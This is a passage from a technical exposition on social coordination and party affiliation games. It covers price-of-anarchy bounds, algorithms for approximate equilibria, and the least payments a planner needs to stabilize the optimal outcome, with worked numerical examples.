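Each firm that leaves gives up 10 and gets 11, while firm 1 loses 10, so each step raises the potential by 1 and lowers welfare by 9. The last row is the only equilibrium, because each of the three firms gets at least 11 from its own format and at most 10 from any other, and once all three are on their own formats, firm 1 also prefers its own. The price of stability is 71/44, or about 1.61, while the bound for four strategies is 1.75. If each firm's own format were worth 10.01 instead of 11, the ratio would be 1.748.

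Equal splitting does not prevent coordination failures, however, since every pair in the location game splits equally.

### Fewer partners, smaller losses

The bound of m becomes useless when there are very many strategies. Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks*, derive bounds that depend on the network of partners instead. The argument is simplest when pairs split equally and each player has at most d partners. At an equilibrium, each player's payoff is at least half of w(i,j) for any pair it belongs to, because it could get that much by joining its partner. So w(i,j) is at most u_i(s) + u_j(s). Summing over all pairs counts each player at most d times, so the joint benefits total at most d·u(s). Each player also gets at least as much as its favourite strategy would give it alone, so tastes add at most another u(s) to the optimum.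 The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1 + d. With four partners each, players get at least a fifth of the optimal welfare at any equilibrium, even if they have a thousand strategies.

Kleer and Schäfer prove the sharper bound 1 + (1 + γ)ρ, where γ is the relationship imbalance and ρ is the largest number of links per player in any part of the network. If a hub's partners have no other links, the network has fewer links than players, so with equal splitting the price of anarchy is below 3, however many partners the hub has. In the location game, all ten firms are linked to each other, so ρ is 45/10 = 4.5 and the bound is 10, the same as the number of strategies.

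In random networks with equal splitting, the price of anarchy almost certainly stays below a constant if players have a fixed number of partners on average as the network grows. If each pair of players is instead linked with a fixed probability, the number of partners grows with the network, and the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

### Restricted choices and joint moves

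All of these bounds require every strategy to be open to every player. In the earlier example with private colours and a common one, the price of anarchy is infinite, because the outcome in which every player chooses a private colour is stable but has zero welfare. Apt and colleagues point out that one can build this example on any network. The proof of the 1/m bound fails here because a player who picks one of its own options at random has no chance of matching a partner who has chosen a private colour.

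Rahn and Schäfer note that no rule for sharing the gains helps either, because a player who switches alone matches nobody and there is nothing to share. But two neighbours who switch to the common colour together both gain. Both groups of researchers therefore study k-equilibria, outcomes in which no group of up to k players can change their choices together and all be better off. A Nash equilibrium is a k-equilibrium with k = 1, and a strong equilibrium is one with k = n, where n is the number of players.

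Apt and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy for k-equilibria is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) when k is at least 2. Their proof considers any group of k players in a k-equilibrium s. If they all switched to their choices in the optimum, at least one of them would not gain. That player's payoff in s is therefore at least what it gets from the rest of the group in the optimum. With that player removed, the same argument applies to the remaining k − 1 players, then to k − 2, and so on. Adding these bounds counts each pair in the group once, when its first member is removed, but welfare counts each pair twice, once for each partner. So in s, the group gets at least half of what its members give each other in the optimum.

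If the group consists of all n players, this proves that a strong equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare. Smaller groups miss the gains from partners outside the group. Averaging over all groups of size k reduces the guarantee by a factor of (k − 1)/(n − 1). For 101 players, the bounds are:

| Largest group that can move together | Price of anarchy at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
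| 2 | 200 |
| 11 | 20 |
| 51 | 4 |
| 101 | 2 |

These figures are close to the worst possible. Suppose 11 insiders have links to everyone, while the other 90 players have links only to the insiders. Insiders can choose a or c, outsiders can choose b or c, and two linked players who choose the same option get 1 each. If everyone chooses c, total welfare is 2,090. If the insiders choose a and the outsiders choose b, it is 110, because each insider matches only the ten others. Yet no group of 11 can improve on this. Each insider already gets 10 and would get at most 10 by moving to c with ten others, and outsiders gain nothing unless an insider moves with them. The best total is 19 times the stable one, compared with the bound of 20.

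Joint moves by small groups help less in some games. According to *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025), the price of anarchy in a charging game with T time steps can be infinite even if groups of up to T − 2 players can move together. It is at most T when groups of T − 1 can do so and prices rise over time.

Rahn and Schäfer extend the result of Apt and colleagues to games with private tastes and links of different strengths. If players switch only when their payoff rises by more than a factor of α, the bound becomes 2α(n − 1)/(k − 1), or 2α for strong equilibria. The bound still requires both partners to gain the same amount from a match. The ten-player example does not meet this condition. Every equilibrium in it is also a strong equilibrium, because none of the nine would give up its strategy even as part of a group, and player 1 gains nothing by moving without them. Joint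 moves can therefore end a coordination failure, but they do not help when unequal shares make every equilibrium bad.

Players may also avoid a bad outcome by choosing one after another. Rahn and Schäfer consider networks without cycles in which players gain only from matching. One player moves first, then its neighbours, then their neighbours, and each player anticipates how those after it will respond. The result is a strong equilibrium with at least half the optimal welfare. In the game with private colours and a common one, for instance, the first player can safely choose the common colour because it knows its neighbours will then do the same.

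On networks with cycles, a strong equilibrium may not exist. Apt and colleagues describe a game with ten players and four colours in which, whatever the outcome, some group of at most three players can gain by switching colours. In their games, where all links are equally strong, there is always an outcome that no pair can improve on. When links differ in strength, such an outcome may not exist, and Rahn and Schäfer prove that deciding whether one does is NP-complete. They also prove that a 2-approximate strong equilibrium, in which players switch only if their payoffs more than double, always exists. By the bound of 2α, it has at least a quarter of the optimal welfare.

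## Computing outcomes that are almost stable

Even when a social coordination game has no equilibrium, it always has an outcome in which no player can raise its payoff by more than a factor of about 1.618 by switching alone. Anshelevich and Sekar find such an outcome with an algorithm that moves each player at most once. They also prove a lower bound on its welfare, which is useful as long as partners don't share their gains too unequally.

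### At most one move per player

The algorithm, called one-shot α-best-response, needs a starting strategy k₀ and a threshold α of at least 1:

1. Put every player on k₀.
2. As long as some player on k₀ could multiply its payoff by at least α by switching, let it move to its best response.
3. Stop when no such player remains.

Players don't move again after leaving k₀, so N players make at most N moves, however large the payoffs are. They can leave in any order.

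The result is an approximate equilibrium with a stability factor of max(α, 1 + 1/α). No player still on k₀ at the end can gain a factor of α by moving, because otherwise the algorithm would have continued. A player i who left k₀ for strategy k had some payoff v just after the move. At that moment, k₀ offered i at most v/α, and no other strategy offered more than v because k was i's best response. Nobody leaves k afterwards, so i's payoff never falls below v.

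Other strategies may become more attractive to i later, but only to a limited extent. Everyone who is on some strategy k′ at the end was either there already when i moved or still on k₀. So at the end, k′ offers i at most what k′ and k₀ together offered it then:

u_i(k′, s_−i) ≤ v + v/α ≤ (1 + 1/α)·u_i(s).

Going back to k₀ is no temptation, since k₀ has only lost players in the meantime.

If the threshold is high, players who stay on k₀ could still gain a lot by switching, and if it is low, players can leave for small gains and may regret it when others settle elsewhere. The guarantee is best when the two terms, α and 1 + 1/α, are equal. This gives α² = α + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. A threshold of 1.5 guarantees a factor of 1.67, and a threshold of 2 guarantees a factor of 2.

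An example with two players shows that the algorithm can come this close to its limit. Both start on strategy 1. Player 1 gets 1.62 from strategy 2 or 3 and nothing from strategy 1, plus 1 if it matches player 2. Player 2 gets 5 from strategy 3 and nothing from anything else. If player 1 moves first and picks strategy 2, its payoff rises from 1 to 1.62. Player 2 then moves to strategy 3. Player 1 could now get 2.62 by switching to strategy 3 as well, which is 1.617 times its current payoff. If player 2 had moved first, player 1 would have followed it to strategy 3, and the outcome would have been an equilibrium.

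For thresholds α above 1.618, the rule that nobody moves twice has no effect. The proof applies at every stage of the algorithm, so a player who has left k₀ can never gain more than a factor of 1 + 1/α by moving again, which is less than α. If players have enough inertia to ignore any improvement smaller than a factor of α, and choose a best response when they do move, they will carry out the algorithm by themselves once a planner has brought them all to the same strategy. The method also extends to groups that leave together and to teams whose members complement each other, which matter for group formation.

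### A better factor for three strategies

With exactly three strategies, Anshelevich and Sekar lower the factor to √2, or about 1.414. Their algorithm builds on the two-pass method for two strategies:

1. Place all players on strategies 1 and 2, and use the two passes so that nobody wants to switch between these two.
2. If some player could multiply its payoff by √2 or more by moving to strategy 3, let it move there for good. Then repeat the two passes for the players still on strategies 1 and 2.
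3. Continue until no player could gain that much from strategy 3.

Each round adds a player to strategy 3, so there are at most N rounds. With 100 players, the algorithm needs at most 10,200 moves.

Players who end up on strategy 1 or 2 clearly satisfy the guarantee. A player i who moved to strategy 3 had a payoff v there that was at least √2 times its previous payoff. It had been content with its choice between strategies 1 and 2, so each of them offered it at most v/√2. Everyone who is on strategy 1 or 2 at the end was on one of the two at that time. Even if they have all gathered on strategy 1, it offers i at most

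v/√2 + v/√2 = √2·v,

and the same is true of strategy 2. Player i's payoff is still at least v, because nobody leaves strategy 3.

In the three-player game without an equilibrium, this algorithm can end with player 1 at home and players 2 and 3 together on strategy 3. Player 3 could then raise its payoff from √2 to 2 by joining player 1, while the others would lose by switching. Total welfare is 4.83. The one-shot algorithm does better in this game. If everyone starts on strategy 1 with a threshold of 1.618, nobody leaves, because the largest available gain is player 2's, from 1 to √2. This outcome has the optimal welfare of 5.41 and is just as stable as the first, since the largest available gain in each is a factor of √2.

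Since no outcome of that game is more stable than this, no algorithm can guarantee a factor below √2. Adding worthless strategies doesn't change this, so the limit also applies to games with four or more strategies. For these, the one-shot algorithm guarantees 1.618, and no later work seems to have closed the gap between √2 and 1.618. It is unclear, for example, whether every game with four strategies has a 1.5-approximate equilibrium. The three-strategy method doesn't extend in an obvious way, because the players not using the fourth strategy would have to be stable among the other three, which may be impossible.

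### How much welfare the outcome preserves

Let F be the total players would get from their private tastes if each had its favourite strategy, and let J be the total joint benefit of all pairs. OPT is at most F + J. The one-shot algorithm secures part of F when its threshold is low and part of J when its threshold is high.

If the threshold is β, total welfare is at least F/β. A player who leaves k₀ gets at least the value of its favourite strategy, because it could have moved there and its payoff doesn't fall later. A player who stays gets at least 1/β of that value, because otherwise it would have left.

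All of J is available at the start, when everyone is on k₀. A player who leaves breaks its matches with those who stay. If the player was getting c from these matches, its partners lose at most γ·c, where γ is the relationship imbalance, so the broken matches were worth at most (1 + γ)·c. With a threshold of α, the player's new payoff is at least α·c. Departures therefore recover at least α/(1 + γ) of the joint benefit they destroy, and total welfare at the end is at least α·J/(1 + γ), as long as α is at most 2.

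For any target α between 1.618 and 2, there are two suitable thresholds. One is α itself. The other is 1/(α − 1), for which the stability factor is

max(1/(α − 1), 1 + (α − 1)) = α.

(A proof sketch in Anshelevich and Sekar's main text misprints this factor, but their appendix has it right.) Their full algorithm runs the one-shot procedure once with each threshold and keeps the outcome with the higher welfare. Both runs start from the most popular strategy, the one with the highest total taste. With m strategies, this adds at least F/m to the welfare of the run with threshold α. The welfare u of the chosen outcome therefore satisfies

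u ≥ (α − 1)·F and u ≥ α·J/(1 + γ) + F/m.

The simplest case is α = 2 with equal splitting, where γ = 1. Ignoring the term F/m, the bounds are then u ≥ F and u ≥ J. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so u is at least half of OPT. In general, ignoring the same term, F is at most u/(α − 1) and J is at most (1 + γ)·u/α. Since OPT ≤ F + J,

u ≥ OPT / (1/(α − 1) + (1 + γ)/α).

This is the guarantee when there are very many strategies, and the term F/m improves it when there are fewer. If shares are very unequal and there are few strategies, another argument gives a better bound. In the run with threshold 1/(α − 1), each player who leaves picks the best of m options. For each player who stays, none of the other m − 1 options is worth more than 1/(α − 1) times that player's payoff. So every player gets at least a fraction 1/(1 + (m − 1)/(α − 1)) of what it gets in the optimum.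 For α = 2, this is 1/m, the same as the guarantee for an equilibrium.

The table gives the guaranteed share of OPT:

| Relationship imbalance γ | α = 2, four strategies | α = 2, very many | α = 1.618, four strategies | α = 1.618, very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

These figures are Anshelevich and Sekar's, except 0.17. They list 0.18, but the formula behind it doesn't apply when shares are so unequal and there are only four strategies.

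With equal splitting and α = 2, the guarantee is exactly 1/(2 − 1/m), the same as for the best equilibrium. Finding the best equilibrium may be impractical, whereas this algorithm needs at most 2N moves, but some players may be able to double their payoffs by switching strategies. Anshelevich and Sekar point out that a designer can increase welfare by raising the cost of switching or by making partners share more equally. The table shows that more equal sharing can matter more. With very many strategies and α = 2, reducing γ from 10 to 2 raises the guarantee from 0.15 to 0.40.

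They also write that running the algorithm is always preferable to letting agents form their own strategies. This is roughly true of the guarantees, but not of every game. Suppose two players gain nothing from matching. Player 1 gets 10 from strategy 1 and nothing from strategy 2, while player 2 gets 6.5 from strategy 1 and 10 from strategy 2. Left to themselves, each picks its better strategy, and they get 20 in total. With α = 1.618, the algorithm starts both on strategy 1, the more popular one, and player 2 stays there because switching would improve its payoff only by a factor of 1.54, so the total is 16.5. With α = 2, one of the two runs has a threshold of 1 and reaches the total of 20.

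### When the guarantee is too pessimistic, and when it is not

The algorithm can do much better than the table suggests. Consider again the four firms that each have their own format, whose only equilibrium is worth 44 although sharing a format would be worth 71. Every format is equally popular, so suppose that all four firms start on firm 1's format, and let α = 2:

- With a threshold of 2, nobody leaves, because firms 2, 3 and 4 could only go from 10 to 11. Welfare is 71.
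- With a threshold of 1, these three firms leave for their own formats. Welfare is 44.

The algorithm keeps the first outcome, which is the optimum. No firm can gain more than a factor of 1.1, so the outcome is a 1.1-approximate equilibrium. The theorem guarantees only a factor of 2 and 57% of the optimal welfare. With α = 1.618, both thresholds are 1.618 and the result is the same.

With α = 1.618, the three firms choosing between formats A and B also end up at their optimum. They start on format B, the more popular one, and firm 1's possible gain from leaving is below the threshold.

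The outcome is much worse in the ten-player game where player 1 takes nearly all of the benefit from every match. Each of the other nine can at least double its payoff by returning to its own strategy. Any outcome with a stability factor below 2 therefore has all nine on their own strategies, which limits total welfare to 119 out of a possible 1,009. No algorithm can exceed that by relaxing stability to 1.618. The factor of 2, like the price of anarchy, would shrink if every player received a fixed extra amount.

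### Games with enemies as well as friends

The guarantee of 1.618 depends on no player losing when another player joins its strategy. In a party affiliation game, this is true of friends but not of enemies. Two friends each gain the weight of their link when they are on the same side, and two enemies each gain it when they are on different sides. The max-cut game is the special case with only enemies. If all links are between friends, everyone can simply choose the same side.

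The one-shot algorithm can fail with just three players in a line. Players a and b are enemies with a link of weight 1, and b and c are enemies with a link of weight 10. All three start on the left, where they get nothing. If a moves to the right first, a and b each get 1. Then b moves to the right too, which raises its payoff from 1 to 10. Player a is now on the same side as its only enemy and gets 0, but it could get 1 by going back, so the outcome is not approximately stable for any finite factor.

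Letting a move again would solve the problem here, but repeated moves can take far too long in larger games. Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2010), in *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games*, construct a max-cut game that behaves like a binary counter. It has n groups of four players, which act as the digits, and two more players who never move. From a certain starting point, every sequence of improving moves takes on the order of 2^n moves, even if players ignore improvements smaller than a factor of 1 + ε, for any ε below 1/(2n). With n = 30, 122 players who ignore any gain below 1.6% still need about a billion moves.

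Looking for an outcome with a high potential does not guarantee one that is almost stable, because the potential can be close to its maximum while some player is very dissatisfied. In a max-cut game, the potential is the total weight of links between the two sides. Suppose two players on opposite sides have a link of weight 1,000, and a third player, whose only link has weight 1, is on the same side as the player it is linked to. The potential is then 1,000 out of a possible 1,001, but the third player gets 0 and could get 1 by switching sides.

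An equilibrium is trivial to find if players may randomize. When everyone tosses a fair coin, each side gives a player half of that player's total link weight on average, so nobody has a reason to do anything else. The problem is PLS-complete only when players must commit to a side. Efficient algorithms for these games have so far reached only a factor of about 2.74, even though such an equilibrium always exists, while the one-shot algorithm reaches 1.618 in games that may not have one.

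### Settling the heaviest players first

Before 2010, the only known guarantee for these games was a factor of d when each player has at most d links, which is of little use in a dense network. Bhalgat and colleagues reduced this factor to 3 + ε for any network and any ε > 0.

A player's weight is the total weight of its links, which is the most the player can ever get. If all players have similar weights, an almost stable outcome is easy to find, because every worthwhile move noticeably raises the potential. Finding one is harder when some players weigh vastly more than others. The algorithm therefore sorts players by weight into layers, each covering a factor of 3n, where n is now the number of players. For 100 players, one layer might contain weights from 1 to 300 and the next weights from 300 to 90,000.

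The plan is to settle the layers one at a time, from the top down. Players have to ignore their links to lower layers when they choose, since nobody there has settled yet. This would be a problem for a player with more than half of its weight in such links, so the algorithm moves any such player down one layer and repeats this until none remain.

Each player moves down at most once, so players don't sink through many layers, which would again mix heavy and light players. The total weight of links that cross the boundary between two layers is initially at most n times the largest weight below the boundary. This total never rises, because a player moves down only if at least half of its weight already crosses the boundary. After a player has moved down once, its links to layers below its new one all cross the next boundary, where the total is at most a third of the player's weight, so it never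 has a reason to move again.

After this rearrangement, the algorithm settles each layer in turn by letting its players make improving moves, counting only links within the layer and to higher layers. These links make up at least half of a player's weight. A player's payoffs from the two sides add up to the weight of its counted links, so once no player in the layer can improve much by moving, each gets at least about half of that weight, or about a quarter of its full weight. Later moves by lighter players cannot reduce this amount, and the player can never get more than the remaining three quarters on the other side. So no player can increase its payoff by more than a factor of about 3 by switching sides.

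The same reasoning shows that in any α-approximate equilibrium of a party affiliation game, each player gets at least 1/(α + 1) of its weight. Total welfare is therefore at least that fraction of the optimum, which is a quarter when α = 3.

### Reaching the outcome through real improvements

Players in the layer-by-layer algorithm ignore some of their links, so a move that looks like an improvement may make them worse off. A planner can compute the outcome this way, but players would not get there by themselves. In *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria* (2014), Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin showed that a short sequence of genuine improvements also leads from any starting point to a (3 + ε)-approximate equilibrium. For a fixed ε, the length of the sequence grows at most with the cube of the number of players. This is compatible with the binary counter, because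 someone has to coordinate the order of the moves and how large a gain justifies each one.

Their algorithm also sorts players into blocks by weight. Only players in two neighbouring blocks move in each phase. Players in the heavier block switch only if they gain a factor of slightly more than 3, and players in the lighter block switch for almost any gain. At the end of the phase, the choices of the heavier block become final. The lighter block takes the role of the heavier one in the next phase.

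By that time, the players in this block have almost reached an equilibrium among themselves, and this limits how much they will still move. The limit comes from what Caragiannis and colleagues call the stretch of a game, the ratio between the highest and lowest potential of its equilibria. For max-cut games, the stretch is at most 3, even if only some of the players can move. Let I be the total weight of links between two movers and O the total weight of links between a mover and someone who cannot move. Let I′ and O′ be the parts of these that connect opposite sides in an equilibrium. Each mover gets at least half of its weight. Adding this up over all movers counts the links between them twice:

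2I′ + O′ ≥ ½·(2I + O), so 2I + O ≤ 4I′ + 2O′.

Subtracting I from both sides, and using I ≥ I′, gives I + O ≤ 3I′ + 2O′. The highest possible potential is therefore at most three times the equilibrium's potential, I′ + O′. If players in the heavier block made many moves that each multiplied their payoffs by more than 3, the potential would rise beyond this limit. This means that few of them move, and they hardly affect players whose choices are already final.

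Four enemies in a line, with links of weight 1, show that the stretch can be 3. One end player must stay on the left and the other on the right. Suppose each middle player is on the same side as the end player next to it, so that only the middle link connects opposite sides. Each middle player gets 1 and would still get 1 after switching alone, so this is an equilibrium with a potential of 1. If the two middle players switched together, all three links would connect opposite sides, for a potential of 3.

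Both algorithms also apply to games in which a payoff depends on up to k players, provided that any player involved in an unsatisfied condition can satisfy it by switching alone. For example, a rule might reward three players unless they all choose the same side. Bhalgat and colleagues reached a factor of 2k − 1 + ε for these games in general, and Caragiannis and colleagues improved it to k + 1 + ε. For k = 3, this lowers the factor from about 5 to about 4. The factor is about 2 for the example rule.

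### Switching groups of players at once

The two middle players in the line can escape their poor equilibrium only by moving together. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) used joint moves to make the first improvement on the factor of 3, lowering it to (1 + 2√13)/3 + ε, or about 2.737 + ε. With minor changes, the algorithm also works for party affiliation games.

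It keeps the system of heavier and lighter blocks, but besides letting players in the lighter block improve one by one, it also looks for a group of them whose joint switch would multiply the group's potential by more than 2.7371. If no such group exists, these players can use a threshold of 2.7371 instead of 3 in the next phase, when they become the heavier block.

There are too many groups to check one by one, so Caragiannis and Jiang use semidefinite programming, which replaces yes-or-no choices with directions in space. A reference direction stands for "switch" and its opposite for "stay". Each player may have any direction in between, which makes the problem efficient to solve by computer. If the best value is zero or less, no suitable group exists. If it is positive, the algorithm converts the directions back into a group. It cuts the space in half at random and switches all players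 in the same half as the reference direction. It repeats this many times and keeps the group that raises the potential most.

Researchers had already used semidefinite programming to find large cuts. Caragiannis and colleagues considered using it in 2014 but did not see how to fit it into their algorithm, because they needed a low stretch for exactly the players who would move in the next phase and could not know in advance who they would be. The new program avoids this problem by covering all possible groups in the lighter block.

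An ordinary random cut would also switch too many players who should stay, and a link that already connects opposite sides may be lost when one of its two players switches. Caragiannis and Jiang therefore rotate each player's direction before cutting, changing its angle to the reference direction, "stay", from θ to (π/2)·(1 − cos θ). A direction 30 degrees from "stay" moves to 12 degrees, which reduces the player's chance of switching from 1 in 6 to 1 in 15. The analysis of this step depends on two inequalities. They proved one in full and the other for directions that lie in a single plane, and checked the remaining cases numerically.

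The factor of 2.7371 still seems to be the best that an efficient algorithm achieves for general networks, rather than the networks of small treewidth that Lampis studied. Nobody seems to have proved that efficient algorithms can't achieve smaller factors, since the known hardness results for max-cut games concern exact equilibria. For congestion games in general, where players share resources that get worse as more players use them, finding an approximate equilibrium with any reasonable factor is as hard as finding an exact one. Caragiannis and Jiang suggest that other ways of rotating the directions might reduce the factor for max-cut games further.

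## Paying players to stay with the best outcome

In the ten-player game where player 1 takes nearly all of the benefit from every match, accepting a stability factor just below 2 recovers almost none of the lost welfare. But each of the nine players who would leave the optimum gains only 1 by leaving, so a planner with a modest budget could pay them to stay.

### The least payment that works

Suppose the planner wants outcome s and offers player i an amount p_i, on condition that i keeps its strategy in s. Player i has no reason to leave if

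u_i(s) + p_i ≥ u_i(k, s_−i) for every strategy k.

The smallest p_i that satisfies this is player i's deviation gain. Adding up over all players gives the least total payment that makes s an equilibrium:

K(s) = Σ (max_k u_i(k, s_−i) − u_i(s)).

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) proves this formula for every finite game in which each player has at least two strategies. It also shows that, with further promises, the same total can make s the only rational outcome. K(s) is zero exactly when s is already an equilibrium. A player paid exactly its deviation gain is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a cautious planner would add a cent to each payment.

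K(s) is easy to compute for a given outcome because the planner only has to compare m payoffs for each of the N players. The formula does not require a potential function or any particular way of sharing benefits. But Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the planner can see what each player does, that the players believe it will pay, and that all payoffs are in a common monetary unit. The last assumption matters here because players in the social coordination game cannot transfer utility to each other, but the planner's payment must still have a definite value to the player who receives it.

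A small payment can stabilize the best outcome even in the three-player game without an equilibrium. If everyone chooses strategy 1, the players get 2.41, 1 and 2, which add up to the optimum of 5.41. Only player 2 wants to leave, because it would get √2, or about 1.41, at home. Paying player 2 the difference of 0.41, or 7.7% of the optimum, removes its incentive to leave.

No other outcome of this game is cheaper to stabilize. In every outcome, some player can raise their payoff either from √2 to 2, a gain of about 0.59, or from at most 1 to at least √2, a gain of at least 0.41.

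### An upper limit on the payment

Anshelevich and Sekar prove that stabilizing the optimum never costs more than F, the total that players would get from their private tastes if each had its favourite strategy. (They write A_T for this total.) Let s* be the optimum, and let X be the set of players who would gain by leaving it. As before, A(s*) is the total taste of all players for their own choices, P(s*) is the total joint benefit of all matched pairs, and J is the total joint benefit of all pairs, matched or not. The proof has four steps:

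1. Ignore what the players in X get from their current partners. The deviation gain of player i is then at most its taste for its best response, plus its share of the joint benefits it would find there, minus its taste for its current strategy. Let Q be the sum of these shares over all players in X.
2. Every pair that contributes to Q is apart in s*, so its joint benefit is not part of P(s*). If both partners want to join each other, Q contains both of their shares, but these add up to only w(i,j). Therefore P(s*) + Q ≤ J.
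3. If everyone chose the same strategy, welfare would be at least J. The optimum is at least as good, so A(s*) + P(s*) ≥ J. Combining this with step 2 gives Q ≤ A(s*).
4. Replace Q by A(s*) in the bound from step 1. A(s*) includes the tastes of the players in X for their current strategies, and these cancel against the tastes that step 1 subtracts. What remains is one taste per player, for its best response if it is in X and for its current strategy otherwise. This sum is at most F.

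The subtraction in step 1 halves the bound. The proof sketch in the conference version by Anshelevich and Sekar omits the subtraction, so its bound is 2F.

A small change to step 3 improves the bound further. If everyone chose the most popular strategy, welfare would be at least J + F/m, so Q is at most A(s*) − F/m and

K(s*) ≤ (1 − 1/m)·F.

In a game with two strategies, for example, the planner never has to pay more than half of F.

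The actual payment is often far below these limits. In the ten-player game, each of the other nine players gets 1 at the optimum and could get 2 by switching to its own strategy, so the planner pays 9. In the game with four firms, when all four use firm 1's format, each of the other three gets 10 and could get 11 from its own format, so the planner pays 3. If they all use firm 2's format instead, total welfare is still 71, but the planner pays only 2, with 1 each going to firms 3 and 4. Firm 2 needs no payment because it has its favourite format, and firm 1 needs none because its three matches are worth 30.

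| Outcome | Welfare | F | Least payment | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, all on strategy 1 | 5.41 | 4.24 | 0.41 | 7.7% |
| Ten players, all on strategy 1 | 1,009 | 118 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Four firms, all on firm 1's format | 71 | 44 | 3 | 4.2% |
| Four firms, all on another firm's format | 71 | 44 | 2 | 2.8% |

For the four firms, the theorem guarantees only that 44 is enough, which is 62% of the optimum and more than 20 times the necessary amount. The gap comes mostly from the first step of the proof, which leaves out the 10 that a firm gets from its current match, even though this offsets nearly all of the 11 it could get by leaving.

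The four-firm example also shows that two outcomes with the same welfare can differ in cost, so a planner should compare them before paying. A planner with a budget of only 1 could not stabilize either version of the optimum, but it could have firms 1, 2 and 3 share firm 2's format while firm 4 keeps its own. Only firm 3 would then need a payment, and welfare would be 62. The first unit of money raises welfare from 44, at the only equilibrium, to 62, and the second raises it to 71.

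Finding the best outcome for a given budget is hard in general. With a budget of zero, the planner would have to decide whether the game has an equilibrium, and that problem is NP-complete when partners can share unequally.

### Either a good approximate equilibrium or a limited payment

The bound on payments fits together with the algorithm for approximate equilibria. For a target α between 1.618 and 2, that algorithm returns an outcome with a welfare of at least (α − 1)·F. Let ρ be the welfare of this outcome as a share of OPT. Then (α − 1)·F ≤ ρ·OPT, and since the planner never has to pay more than F,

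K(s*) ≤ F ≤ ρ/(α − 1)·OPT.

So if the algorithm finds only an approximate equilibrium with low welfare, the planner can stabilize the optimum with small payments. In an example from Anshelevich and Sekar, a 1.618-approximate equilibrium has only a tenth of the optimal welfare, and the planner can stabilize the optimum by paying at most 0.1/0.618, or about 16%, of the optimal welfare.

The algorithm can do this badly only in rather extreme games. Its welfare guarantees imply that ρ can be as low as 0.1 at α = 1.618 only if there are at least seven strategies and some player gets more than 12 times as much from a match as its partner. The ten-player game meets both conditions. The algorithm returns the outcome in which everyone is on their own strategy, which is worth 118, so ρ is 0.117. The formula limits the payment to at most 19% of the optimum, but only 0.9% is necessary.

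The formula gives a weak bound when ρ is high. For ρ = 0.7 and α = 1.618, it allows payments of up to 113% of OPT. A planner who only wants a limit on the budget is better off using F itself, which is never larger than the bound based on ρ. The planner can calculate F from each player's highest taste, without running the algorithm or knowing the optimum.

### When the optimum is too hard to find

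The planner can compute the payments for any given outcome, but finding the optimum is NP-hard when there are more than two strategies. Anshelevich and Sekar therefore also consider an outcome that an efficient algorithm can find, with at least 0.8535 times the optimal welfare. The planner can stabilize it within the same limit of F.

The algorithm comes from Langberg, Rabani and Swamy's *Approximation Algorithms for Graph Homomorphism Problems*, which studies how to divide a network into groups, each containing one fixed member, to maximize the total weight of links within groups. In the social coordination game, each fixed member stands for a strategy, and the weight of a player's link to that member represents the player's taste for the strategy. How partners share a benefit makes no difference, because only the total counts towards welfare.

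The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which players can divide themselves among strategies. A player might put half of itself on strategy 1 and half on strategy 2. A pair's joint benefit counts in proportion to the overlap between the two partners. If one partner is entirely on strategy 1 and the other is only half on it, the overlap is ½. This problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and its value is at least OPT because players can still choose a single strategy.

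To turn the fractions into whole choices, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random strategy and a random threshold between 0 and 1. Each player who does not yet have a strategy gets this one if the player's fraction for it is at least the threshold. A player ends up with each strategy with a probability equal to the player's fraction for it, so the value from the players' tastes stays the same on average. However, the two players in a pair can get different strategies. A pair with overlap C gets the same strategy with a probability of at least C/(2 − C), which is only a third for an overlap of ½.

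Putting everyone on one strategy has the opposite effect, since it keeps every joint benefit but may satisfy few tastes. The algorithm computes both outcomes and returns the better one. To see what this guarantees, imagine choosing the first outcome with probability λ and the second otherwise. On average, this keeps at least a fraction λ of the value of tastes in the linear program and a fraction ½ + √(λ(1 − λ)) of the value of joint benefits. The two fractions are equal when

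λ = ½ + √2/4 ≈ 0.8535,

and the better of the two outcomes is at least as good as this average.

Langberg and colleagues also show that the value of the linear program can be up to about 7/6 times the true optimum. A guarantee that relies on this program therefore cannot exceed 6/7, or about 0.857. *Approximation algorithms for the vertex happiness* (2016) cites no other study of the problem, but reports that an extension of the method to a more general problem has a ratio at least as high.

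The proof of the payment limit also works for the algorithm's outcome because it uses the optimality of s* only once, in step 3, to show that welfare is at least J. Welfare is also at least J in any outcome that is at least as good as putting everyone on one strategy. The algorithm makes this comparison, for which Anshelevich and Sekar use the most popular strategy. The upper limit on payments is the same as for the optimum, but the actual payments can differ.

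If F is small compared with OPT, the planner does not need the linear program. Assigning everyone the most popular strategy gives welfare of at least J, which is at least OPT − F, and payments of at most F stabilize this outcome. If F is a tenth of OPT, for example, the outcome has at least 90% of the optimal welfare and requires payments of at most 10% of OPT.

### How small the payments are

Anshelevich and Sekar conclude that "a little incentivizing goes a long way". Whether the theorems support this depends on the ratio x = F/OPT, which measures how much tastes matter compared with the best possible outcome. The planner may have to pay up to x·OPT, while a 2-approximate equilibrium has a guaranteed welfare of x·OPT. At x = 0.1, the payments are small. But at x = 0.5, if shares are very unequal and there are many strategies, the theorems guarantee only a 2-approximate equilibrium worth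 half of the optimum, or the optimum itself with payments of up to half its value.

Some games come very close to these limits. Consider a game with 100 strategies and 101 players. Player 1 gets nothing from any strategy itself but gains a fixed amount for each player it matches. Each of the other 100 players gets 1 from a different favourite strategy and nothing from matching. Any of these players not on its favourite gets zero and could get 1 by switching, so all 100 choose their favourites in every approximate equilibrium, however large the stability factor. Player 1 then always matches exactly one of them. In the optimum, everyone chooses the same strategy, so 99 players are not on their favourites and must be paid to stay.

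| Player 1's gain per match | Optimum | Any approximate equilibrium | Least payment for the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
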